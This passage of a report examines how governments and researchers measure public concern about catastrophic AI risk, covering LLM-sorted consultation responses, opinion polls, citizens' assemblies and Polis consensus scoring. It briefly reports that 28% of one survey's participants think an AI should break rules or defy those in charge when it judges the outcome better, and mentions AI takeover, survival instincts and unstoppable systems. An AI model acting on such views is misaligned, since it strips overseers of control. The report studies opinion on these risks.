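| Catastrophe responses found, out of 30 | 0 | 27 |
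| Unrelated responses filed under catastrophe | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94.7% |
| Recall for catastrophe | 0% | 90% |

A is more accurate, but B's false alarms are easier for a ministry to correct than A's mistakes. An official can read the 77 responses that B filed under catastrophe in an afternoon and remove the ones that don't belong. Finding A's mistakes would mean rereading every response.

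ISED's pipeline may have found every response about extinction, and the drafters may then have left them out. ISED didn't use the word "extinction" in its report on the 2023 consultation either, so the models may not have caused the omission.

### A test with known themes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, tested how many themes from published reports a similar process could recover. They used a language model to extract and group remarks about the economic effects of AI from Reddit, where it found 122,191 relevant quotations, and from interviews that a chatbot conducted with 1,058 American adults. For comparison, two researchers listed 22 themes from six reports on related subjects by bodies such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. The workflow recovered 16 of the 22 themes (73%) from each source.

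Four themes were missing from both sets of results: more funding for AI research, tax incentives for AI, the hope that AI might reduce bias in hiring, and the belief that AI won't much affect one's own job. These views would probably come from people who are fairly relaxed or enthusiastic about AI. The missing views are therefore not necessarily alarming ones, and when most respondents are anxious, the calm minority's views may be left out.

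The 73% is an imperfect measure of recall because the 22 themes came from other documents, and perhaps hardly anyone on Reddit asked for tax breaks for AI companies. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the misses in the interviews to the chatbot not having asked about those subjects. The workflow also produced 13 themes that weren't on the researchers' list, including universal basic income, so it sometimes picked up topics that the published reports had not.

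Still, the instructions to the model give some reason to worry that it would miss rare views. Liu and colleagues asked it for the most prevalent themes and told it to merge close variants into broader ones. It worked through the quotations in batches of 500, so a theme that appeared in 0.5% of them would turn up two or three times in a typical batch and have little chance of counting as prevalent. If the workflow can miss six of the 22 known themes, which were prominent enough to appear in major reports, it would presumably miss a larger share of rare ones.

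### Recall, counts and quotations

Officials could deal with much of this by reporting recall for each rare theme they care about. To measure it, people have to read a random sample of responses, without seeing the model's labels, and count how many mention the theme. If 3% of responses mention catastrophe, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 that do. A classifier that finds 27 of those has a measured recall of 90%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. If only 0.5% mention catastrophe, people would have to read about 6,000 responses to find 30.

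An easier check is to search for phrases like "extinction", "wipe us out" and "engineered virus" and see how the classifier labeled the responses that contain them. This would miss someone who writes only that she doubts her grandchildren will grow up, but it would quickly show if the classifier had missed all 30.

Even with high recall, drafters can leave a theme out of the summary. The ministry should therefore publish the number of people and answers for every theme, including small ones. It should also quote some outlying responses in full, because a warning like that of Helen, the microbiologist, would be lost in a total for "security".

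Officials can't check every rare theme by hand, because a large consultation contains hundreds of them. If they check only for catastrophe, they favor people who warn of it over people with other unusual views. They could reduce this problem by publishing the list of themes before sorting any responses and letting outsiders add to it, including people who think AI is mostly hype. Striking quotations can also make a view look more popular than it is, so the number of responses expressing that view should appear next to the quotation.

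### Comparing official reports with the research literature

When researchers have no submissions to compare with an official report, they need another benchmark. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from 18 US state committees on AI with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. The paper calculates the share of state reports and the share of research documents that mention each category, however briefly.

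One category, covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, appeared in 57% of the research documents. The figure for the state reports is 13% in the paper's text and 16% in its table. The real number is probably three of the 18 reports, since 13% isn't a possible share of 18. Even that may overstate the committees' concern about mass death, because a report that warned only of hackers would count. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was mentioned in 48% of the research documents and none of the state reports.

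Migineishvili and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether differences like these could be due to chance. The test calculates how many mentions each category would get if state committees and researchers spread their attention in the same way, then adds up how far the actual counts depart from those numbers. The result was 40.04, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.5% of the time.

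To see which categories were responsible, they looked for those whose counts differed most from the expected counts. Their cut-off was lenient. They describe it as 90% confidence, but it is nearer 80% for differences in either direction, and with 24 categories a few might cross it by chance. The test also assumes that each observation belongs to only one category, but a single report can mention a dozen risks, so the p-value is approximate. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between three of the 18 reports and 57% of the research.

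It's much less clear that the committees omitted something they should have included. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, since the research documents are in the database because they classify AI risks. The committees had other jobs, with Wisconsin's serving as a task force on the workforce and South Dakota's also studying children's access to the internet. The reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages.

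The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone had raised mass harm with the committees. That may have depended on who they heard from. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups.

A problem can appear in a low share of documents without being neglected. Half of the state reports mentioned that AI systems can work less well for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents, yet few people who know the field would believe that researchers are neglecting this problem.

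## Opinion polls and survey experiments with the public

Polling firms recruit respondents to resemble the population, which removes much of the self-selection that affects written consultations. But the firms also write the questions, and the share of people who seem worried about an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the wording. Between 2024 and 2026, published figures ranged from 9% of British adults to 78% of American adults.

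### Naming a danger and picking one from a list

In *British public perception of existential risks*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) report on a summer 2024 survey that asked 1,452 British adults to name, without prompts, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. A language model sorted the answers into categories, people checked the categories, and Elsey and Moss weighted the results to match the adult population. They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which also used an open-ended question, found that about 7% of people named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

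An open question like this measures which causes come to mind. Because respondents can name only three, someone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely cause of extinction gives the same answers as someone who thinks AI is harmless. Someone who does name AI may still think extinction very unlikely, because the question is only about which causes are most likely.

The polling company YouGov asks people to choose up to three causes from a closed list. The share of Britons choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, according to *There has been a 10pt increase* (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 US adults a similar list in August 2025, and 16% chose AI, while 3% chose a zombie apocalypse. AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

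About twice as many Britons picked AI from a list as named it unprompted. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were a year apart and used different panels. Climate change went the other way, from 58% unprompted to 38% on the list. Elsey and Moss explain that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have averaged about two. Every danger should therefore have scored lower on the list, but AI scored higher. They suggest that some people don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, and that others do but worry about looking silly. An official who relies on a blank box for "other concerns" is likely to miss both groups.

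A closed list measures how AI ranks against a person's other fears, so those fears affect the result. In YouGov's American poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, which makes Democrats look less worried about it. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. With groups this small, the six-point difference on AI could also be chance. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when YouGov asked directly about this risk in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Some of that reversal must be a real change in opinion, since the figures in 2023 were 42% for liberals and 45% for conservatives.

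### Asking directly

Pollsters can also ask for a probability. When Rethink Priorities did this in the United States in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The two figures differ because a large cluster of people answered close to zero and the rest spread out over much higher numbers. The exact figures deserve little weight, because few people have practice in telling a 1% risk from a 5% one, and some probably write 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

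Most pollsters instead ask respondents to choose between verbal descriptions of the risk. Public First polled Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after the public warnings from inside Anthropic. The Russian state agency Sputnik, in a Chinese-language report (2026), gives the fullest breakdown: 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. The headline figure depends on which answers are counted. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines the first two groups, although someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily afraid. Sputnik led with the 78% who saw any risk, and no outlet seems to have led with the 17%.

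Questions about concern produce similarly large majorities. In Britain, 75% of the 1,287 adults YouGov polled in December 2025 were very or somewhat concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. With this wording, respondents could say they were somewhat concerned even if they thought the threat was unlikely.

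On 10 September 2026, YouGov (2026) used a stricter wording, asking the British public whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. This makes people choose, but two people who both put the chance at 3% could answer differently. YouGov summed up British opinion that month in the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but in October its *Britons are concerned about AI* described worries that centred on privacy and trust. People can be alarmed about extinction when a pollster raises it and still think mostly about their data the rest of the time.

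| Format | Who answered, and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name three causes of extinction, no list (Elsey and Moss) | British adults, summer 2024 | 9% name it |
| Choose up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | British adults, 2023 | 17% choose it |
| Choose up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | US adults, August 2025 | 16% choose it |
| Estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) | US adults, 2023 | Median 15%, commonest answer about 1% |
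| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity (Sputnik, on the Politico poll) | US adults, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher |
| Say how concerned you are (YouGov) | British adults, December 2025 | 75% concerned |
| Say how concerned you are (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned |

Opinion shifted between 2023 and 2026, so not all of the variation in the table comes from the wording. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to give each format to a random half of one sample in the same week. But even within 2023, the wording made a big difference. Only 17% of Britons chose AI from the list that year, while 64% told YouGov that the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI.

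The answers can also look contradictory. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". Six months later, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and human survival. The second figure might be expected to be lower, since anyone worried that AI threatens human survival is also concerned about AI. Some people will have become more worried over the summer, but many others probably ticked "cautious" (54%) in the spring and saw no need to tick "concerned" as well.

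Answers to policy questions also vary with the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced AI, and 31% wanted development to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of their systems, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

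### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think it does harm to raise the subject at all. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, argues against the editorial. An essay in Undark says AI companies have a motive to point to a hypothetical threat, because they sacrifice much less that way than by dealing with the harm they already cause. If the critics are right, a ministry that asks about extinction might get fewer useful answers about biased hiring software.

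Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. (The first experiment covered only capability, and the second only likelihood and impact.)

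As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. But the capability rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third.

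One result fits the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They measured the same thing in the larger third experiment and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Working back from the p-value, the true effect in that experiment probably lay somewhere between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as big as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

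Participants reasonably thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but oddly, they rated the two about equally for how much they would matter if they happened. Taken literally, this means that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Most people probably either weren't picturing extinction when they answered or had already given immediate harms a nine and had little room left on the scale. Either way, a rating of concern about "existential risk" may not mean what a philosopher would take it to mean.

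The experiments can't settle whether talk of extinction distracts governments or newspapers. The participants were members of the public who saw five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only one front page. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords committee's warning that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Testing for that kind of distraction would mean tracking bills, research grants and news coverage over several years. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes describes the finding modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" draw attention away from present problems.

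For the purpose of designing a consultation, however, ordinary people were the right group to test. A question about extinction probably won't stop respondents from caring about bias or job losses. It could still displace those subjects if the form lets people tick only three concerns, but that is an easily fixed fault in the form.

### Does talk of extinction leave people cold?

The opposite worry is that warnings of extinction make no impression on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI regulation. They think extinction from AI is a real possibility, but that campaigners should mostly talk about something else. In their view, people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own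 lives.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans judged which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst, although among people aged 18 to 24 existential risk came fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well.

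This is decent evidence about those 18 messages but weaker evidence about the themes, because each theme had only three messages and one weak message can pull down the average. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this happened to mental health. The method also forces people to rank the messages, so a message can finish last and still persuade. And the test took place 11 months before the warnings of September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one awkward precedent, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with shifting American opinion on nuclear war. They argue that viewers had Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War to draw on. That's plausible, but it suggests that extinction can move people once they can picture how it would happen.

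Even if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that extinction is a poor theme for a campaign, it doesn't follow that a ministry should leave it out of a consultation. Campaigners want people to act, whereas officials are supposed to find out what people think, and it is useful for them to learn that someone has considered the risk and doesn't see it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. A ministry that never asks about the subject will hear about it only from the small share of people who raise it unprompted and from those who have been to a drafting workshop.

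The message test is a good reason to word the question differently. Officials could ask how concerned people are that someone might use AI to make a virus that kills more than a million people, and ask separately about AI systems that nobody can shut down. Separate questions matter because 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Asking about jobs instead of extinction, as a campaigner might, would change the subject of the question, not just its wording. Officials should also start with an open question about AI, before suggesting any ideas, and give people who think the whole subject is hype a way to say so.

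### What a poll adds to a consultation

A poll can correct for who responds, which Canada's consultation on its AI strategy could not do even with thousands of responses. YouGov's American poll of 1,128 people had a margin of error of 3.8 points, but that figure covers only random sampling error. YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered for its panel, and it can weight them by age, education and past vote but not by how they feel about computers. Hoes and Gilardi, like Rethink Priorities, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, which has the same weakness.

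Polls are much worse at recording why people hold a view. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents weren't concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Some presumably think the idea is science fiction, some trust the engineers, and some are more worried about their rent, but the results group them all together. Polls also give no extra weight to special knowledge. If Helen, the microbiologist, were one of 1,000 respondents, her warning about engineered viruses would count for a tenth of a percentage point.

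In 2026, YouGov used an AI system to interview Britons in open-ended conversations about the reasons for their views. Misuse and online harms came up in 32% of the interviews. One man in the North West thought that the manipulation of news and social media would "all end in chaos", but further questions would be needed to tell whether he meant a bad election or the collapse of civilisation. The interviews provided reasons, but the sample wasn't representative, so they can't reliably show how common these concerns are among the public, which is the main use of polls.

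Many people who tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" about human survival may never have thought about it before. The organisers of citizens' panels try to address this by giving a representative group of people evidence, time and a chance to argue with one another before asking what they think.

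## Citizens' panels and online deliberation

A citizens' panel, also called a citizens' assembly or jury, brings together a few dozen people, chosen by lot, for several days. The members hear from experts, discuss what they heard and write recommendations. They have much more time to think than poll respondents, but the organisers also have much more influence over what they think about.

### Four days in Lausanne

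In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random, asking people to fill in a survey about AI and say whether they would join the assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from this group in a lottery weighted so that the assembly would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and political leaning.

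The lottery removes less self-selection than one might expect, because the 177 were about 2.5% of the people who got the letter. The organisers could correct for education but not for wanting to spend two weekends talking about AI.

On the first day, a professor from the AI centre explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and the issues around open models and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. After more expert talks on the second day, the panel members had sorted their concerns into eight clusters by evening. They cut these to five on the third day and wrote proposals on the fourth, voting where they couldn't agree. The 20 final proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force on cybercrime.

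None of the 20 is specifically about AI that people can't control. Yet in the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than had the same level of concern about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of all answers, so between 21% and 43% of respondents chose it, depending on how many people picked two priorities.

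Some of the concern remains in the preamble, where the members call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They may have felt that Switzerland could do more about job losses than about uncontrollable AI. They also decided not to treat one of the eight clusters as a separate issue, but the organisers don't say which one. The briefing could partly explain why the concern faded, since loss of control and mass-casualty attacks aren't among the topics the organisers list. But the members wrote proposals about copyright, which isn't listed either.

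By the end, the members reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The organisers describe no comparison group, so it's hard to tell whether the change came from the expert talks or from spending four friendly days at a technical university. The shift doesn't prove that the briefing was biased, because people often become less afraid of a technology once they understand it. Still, an AI research centre supplied much of the teaching, and the result would be easier to trust if somebody else had chosen the speakers.

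### Voting on other people's statements

Online deliberation platforms such as Polis let participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those written by others. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that are popular across the groups. Unlike citizens' panels, these platforms don't require participants to attend lectures, and thousands of people can take part at once.

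In a citizens' panel, the organisers choose the topic and the witnesses, and the members decide what to recommend. On a voting platform, participants write much of the agenda themselves, so Helen, the microbiologist who worries about engineered viruses, could submit her concern for a vote without waiting for an expert to mention it. But the organisers still choose the overall question, write the first statements so that early visitors have something to vote on, remove statements they consider unsuitable and decide how to rank the rest. As in a poll, some votes may also come from people who have never thought about the subject.

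### Ranking AI risks for OpenAI in 2023

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, ran an early test of this approach on AI risk. It asked 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, to rank what mattered most to them in making AI safe (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants and respond to the findings.

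Participants used a website called AllOurIdeas, which showed them two statements at a time and asked which they preferred. Each statement completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". Participants could also add their own statements. Each statement got a "priority score" based on its ratio of wins to losses. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

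The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they couldn't act on. One removed statement was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Excluding statements they couldn't act on is defensible in an exercise meant to help choose safety tests for language models, but it meant that nobody could vote for a blanket objection to the technology.

The highest-scoring statement (67) was that people should fully understand AI systems and that relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second (66). Participants, not organisers, wrote all of the top five statements. A demand to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" scored lowest (20). The next lowest were a statement that AI should be as free to speak as people are (33) and "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" (35).

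The project cited the bottom two statements as evidence that people reject a "Wild West". It put the third in an appendix, although that statement's low score suggests that people didn't favor the strictest kind of regulation either. But a low score doesn't show that most people disagreed with a statement. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may still prefer a statement about making sure AI helps people.

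The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by average score:

| Rank | Category | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (monopolies, arms races, open source) | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 |
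| 9 | Social and economic | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of heavy-handed rules) | 3 |

(The counts add up to 166, so some statements were apparently in more than one category.)

The most extreme risks were mainly under "Advanced AI", which covered AI agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts. This category ranked sixth overall and third among the 11 that describe a type of harm, which is fairly high for a subject that few people mention unprompted. But the organisers put biological weapons under "Misuse", together with scams and misinformation, so the ranking can't show how much people worried about a mass-casualty attack.

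The top three categories are all about how to manage risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. That holds for the averages, but "Oversight" included how far people can control AI systems, so a participant who feared losing control of AI could have expressed that by voting for oversight. A statement in favour of sufficient regulation is also easy to like, while a statement about a particular danger will appeal mostly to people who believe in it. The project itself counted the third, fourth and fifth-ranked statements as concerns about misuse.

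The emphasis also depended on whether the organisers looked at single statements or categories. Overreliance became one of four main findings because the top statement mentioned it, and the project recommended that companies develop tests for it. Yet "Cognitive impact", the category for which the project suggested such tests, ranked twelfth. "Advanced AI" ranked sixth and got no recommendation of its own, although the appendix suggests testing for power-seeking and "existentially risky" behaviour.

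Six participants later joined OpenAI for a roundtable. One worried that governments would come to rely on AI because it made better decisions, and that people would then lose control over their lives. The project reported this as overreliance, but a safety researcher might well have called it loss of control.

In its response, OpenAI said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to its grants for ten teams working on democratic input and to its network of outside testers. It also promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but didn't name a decision it would change. Nor did it discuss the "Advanced AI" category, which is understandable, since discussing it wasn't among the recommendations.

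### Later exercises and their agendas

The results are more than three years old, and later exercises have mostly covered other topics. The Collective Intelligence Project next worked with Anthropic to let the public write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans cast 38,252 votes on Polis, and how the researchers trained a model on the most widely supported statements. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. They also removed proposals they couldn't carry out by changing the chatbot's rules, such as having it report illegal activity. Participants could propose that the chatbot refuse to help with weapons, but whether anyone should build more powerful systems was outside the exercise's scope.

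In 2025, the project moved on to regular international surveys with some deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites AI companies, governments and campaign groups to submit questions for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, including questions about the risks that most concern them, so catastrophic risk can be included if a partner raises it. The scale is a little unclear because the organisation's *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants in 2025, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. Some people may have taken part more than once, which could explain the different participant totals but not the extra round.

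The project says it wants to capture "minority concerns" as well as majority opinion. Its review of the year highlights fairness, misinformation, transparency and safeguards for personal AI agents, but doesn't list catastrophic harm among the main concerns. However, 28% of participants thought an AI system should break the rules or defy the people in charge when it works out that doing so would give a better result. People who fear losing control of AI would probably want to know about that minority, but a summary of the majority view would leave it out.

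Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, in which a sample of people answer questions before and after they read briefing materials and discuss them. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll the lab held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, a kind of comparison the Swiss assembly lacked. The poll concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas like hiring, healthcare and housing, not generative AI. Any change of opinion it found therefore can't show whether learning about catastrophic risk makes people more or less worried.

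A month later the same lab worked with Meta and several other companies on a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents. Stanford University says the 2026 forum will include more companies and cover a wider range of subjects.

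### How consensus scoring buries a divisive concern

Even when participants do raise catastrophic risk, it can drop out when the organisers rank the statements. On Polis, the software first sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how the platform then scores each statement. For every group, it calculates:

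(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

This estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The extra 1 and 2 prevent extreme results when only a few people have voted. The software then multiplies all the groups' estimates together.

Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes on two statements. The first is "AI could wipe out humanity, and governments should treat this as a priority". In group A 90 people agree with it and in group B 20 do, so its score is 91/102 × 21/102, or about 0.18. The second is "Companies should tell people when they are talking to an AI". In each group 80 people agree with it, so its score is 81/102 × 81/102, or about 0.63.

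| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could wipe out humanity | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Tell people they are talking to an AI | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| A new statement with no votes | – | – | – | 0.25 |

A majority of all participants agree with the statement about extinction, but it ranks below one that nobody has voted on. Even if all 100 members of Group A agreed with it, its score would rise only to about 0.20, because the score cannot exceed the figure for the least favourable group.

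Polis's designers largely intended this. They wanted to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", so they chose a score that even one small group can keep low by opposing a statement together. That protects a group from having others' priorities imposed on it, but doesn't help it get its own priorities into the summary. The score works well for finding a policy that nearly everyone can accept, but badly for finding out what people fear, because a fear can be important, and even correct, when half the participants think it's silly.

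Huang and colleagues used this score to decide which statements to include in the chatbot's rules. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the rules would contain about as many ideas as Anthropic's existing ones. Their participants fell into two groups, so a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in each. A statement that everyone in the first group supported would still have failed if only 70% of the second group agreed.

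A minority view doesn't always lose, however. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of 70 people and a group of 30, in which 60 of the 100 support a statement. If support is 60% in both groups, the Polis score is 0.36, leaving out the small adjustment for missing votes. If all 30 people in the smaller group agree and only 30 of the other 70 do, the score rises to 0.43. Remesh, the platform used for Global Dialogues, scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group, so the even split would score higher there. The two platforms can therefore rank the same two statements in opposite orders, and few readers of the results are likely to know which formula the organisers used.

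Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division into groups, when people may divide one way on free speech and another way on extinction. They propose measuring a statement's support among both the supporters and the opponents of every other statement, and averaging the results. In their experiments this was much less sensitive to missing votes, but it would still favour statements with wide support, as all such scores are meant to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a statement can count as bridging without being representative of the whole group.

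### Keeping divisive views in the results

The simplest remedy is to publish each group's most distinctive statements alongside the consensus ones. Polis already supports this, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that participants can read the representative comments of groups that think differently from them. Huang and colleagues published the statements that set their two groups apart, along with examples of statements that fell below the cut-off. This is useful, though only the statements above the cut-off went into the model. Publishing distinctive statements also doesn't help a view whose supporters are spread across groups. If 30% of each group worry about extinction, the concern won't be distinctive of either group, and its consensus score will be only about 0.09.

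Organisers can also guarantee places on the final list. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tests several ways of doing this on data from Remesh. One is a rule called justified representation. Suppose 200 people vote and the list has room for four statements. Whenever 50 of them all agree with some statement, at least one of those 50 must agree with a statement on the final list.

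This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the example above, 110 people agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, far more than 50, but the organisers can still leave that statement off the list. Because 160 people agreed that companies should tell them when they are talking to an AI, and only 40 did not, any group of 50 must include at least ten people who support the disclosure statement. Listing that one statement is therefore enough to satisfy the rule.

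Hafid and colleagues recognise that a couple of very popular statements can satisfy the rule. They also test a stricter version, in which each chosen statement must represent about the same number of people, and add a requirement that the statements not be too similar. This combination gave the best compromise between representation and diversity for lists of up to about five statements, though no method was best on every measure. Even the strict rules don't guarantee a place on the list to a group below the size threshold. If 3% of participants share a concern, the list would need 34 places to guarantee them one.

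For catastrophic risk, it would probably be better to openly reserve a few places in the report. Organisers could let each opinion group choose two statements, and add a few that small numbers of people supported strongly, with the vote counts next to them. Someone would have to choose these additions, and AI sceptics should get the same treatment as people who fear extinction. In a citizens' panel, where members often settle disagreements by vote, a dissent note can serve a similar purpose.

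Panels also need balanced witnesses, because none of this helps if participants have never heard the case for or against a concern. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives good reasons to think that it isn't enough to invite one person who expects AI to kill everyone and one who thinks that idea is a distraction from bias and surveillance. People who work on AI also disagree about whether recent progress is a real step change, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and their answers don't divide neatly into two camps. With only those two witnesses, a panel might never hear from someone who doubts that AI will take over but thinks it could help an amateur make a virus.

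No formula for dividing time between witnesses is neutral. A fringe view can look more widely held than it is if it gets half the session, or silly if it gets five minutes. Organisers could ask people from several camps to approve the briefing materials, let panel members call extra witnesses after the first day, and publish the names of everyone who spoke. They could also ask members about catastrophic risk before and after the briefing, and put the same questions to a control group.

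The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* reports that recommendations from a March 2026 meeting include a citizens' assembly on AI. If it goes ahead, its organisers will have to decide whether the briefing should cover catastrophic risk. They will probably ask AI researchers for advice, but those researchers also disagree about the risk.

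## Surveys of AI researchers

Several teams have emailed surveys to thousands of AI researchers to measure how much their views on catastrophic risk differ. AI experts have no register like the ones for doctors, so each team has to decide who counts as an expert. Most of the people contacted never reply, so each team also has to consider whether those who do are representative.

### Who counts as an expert

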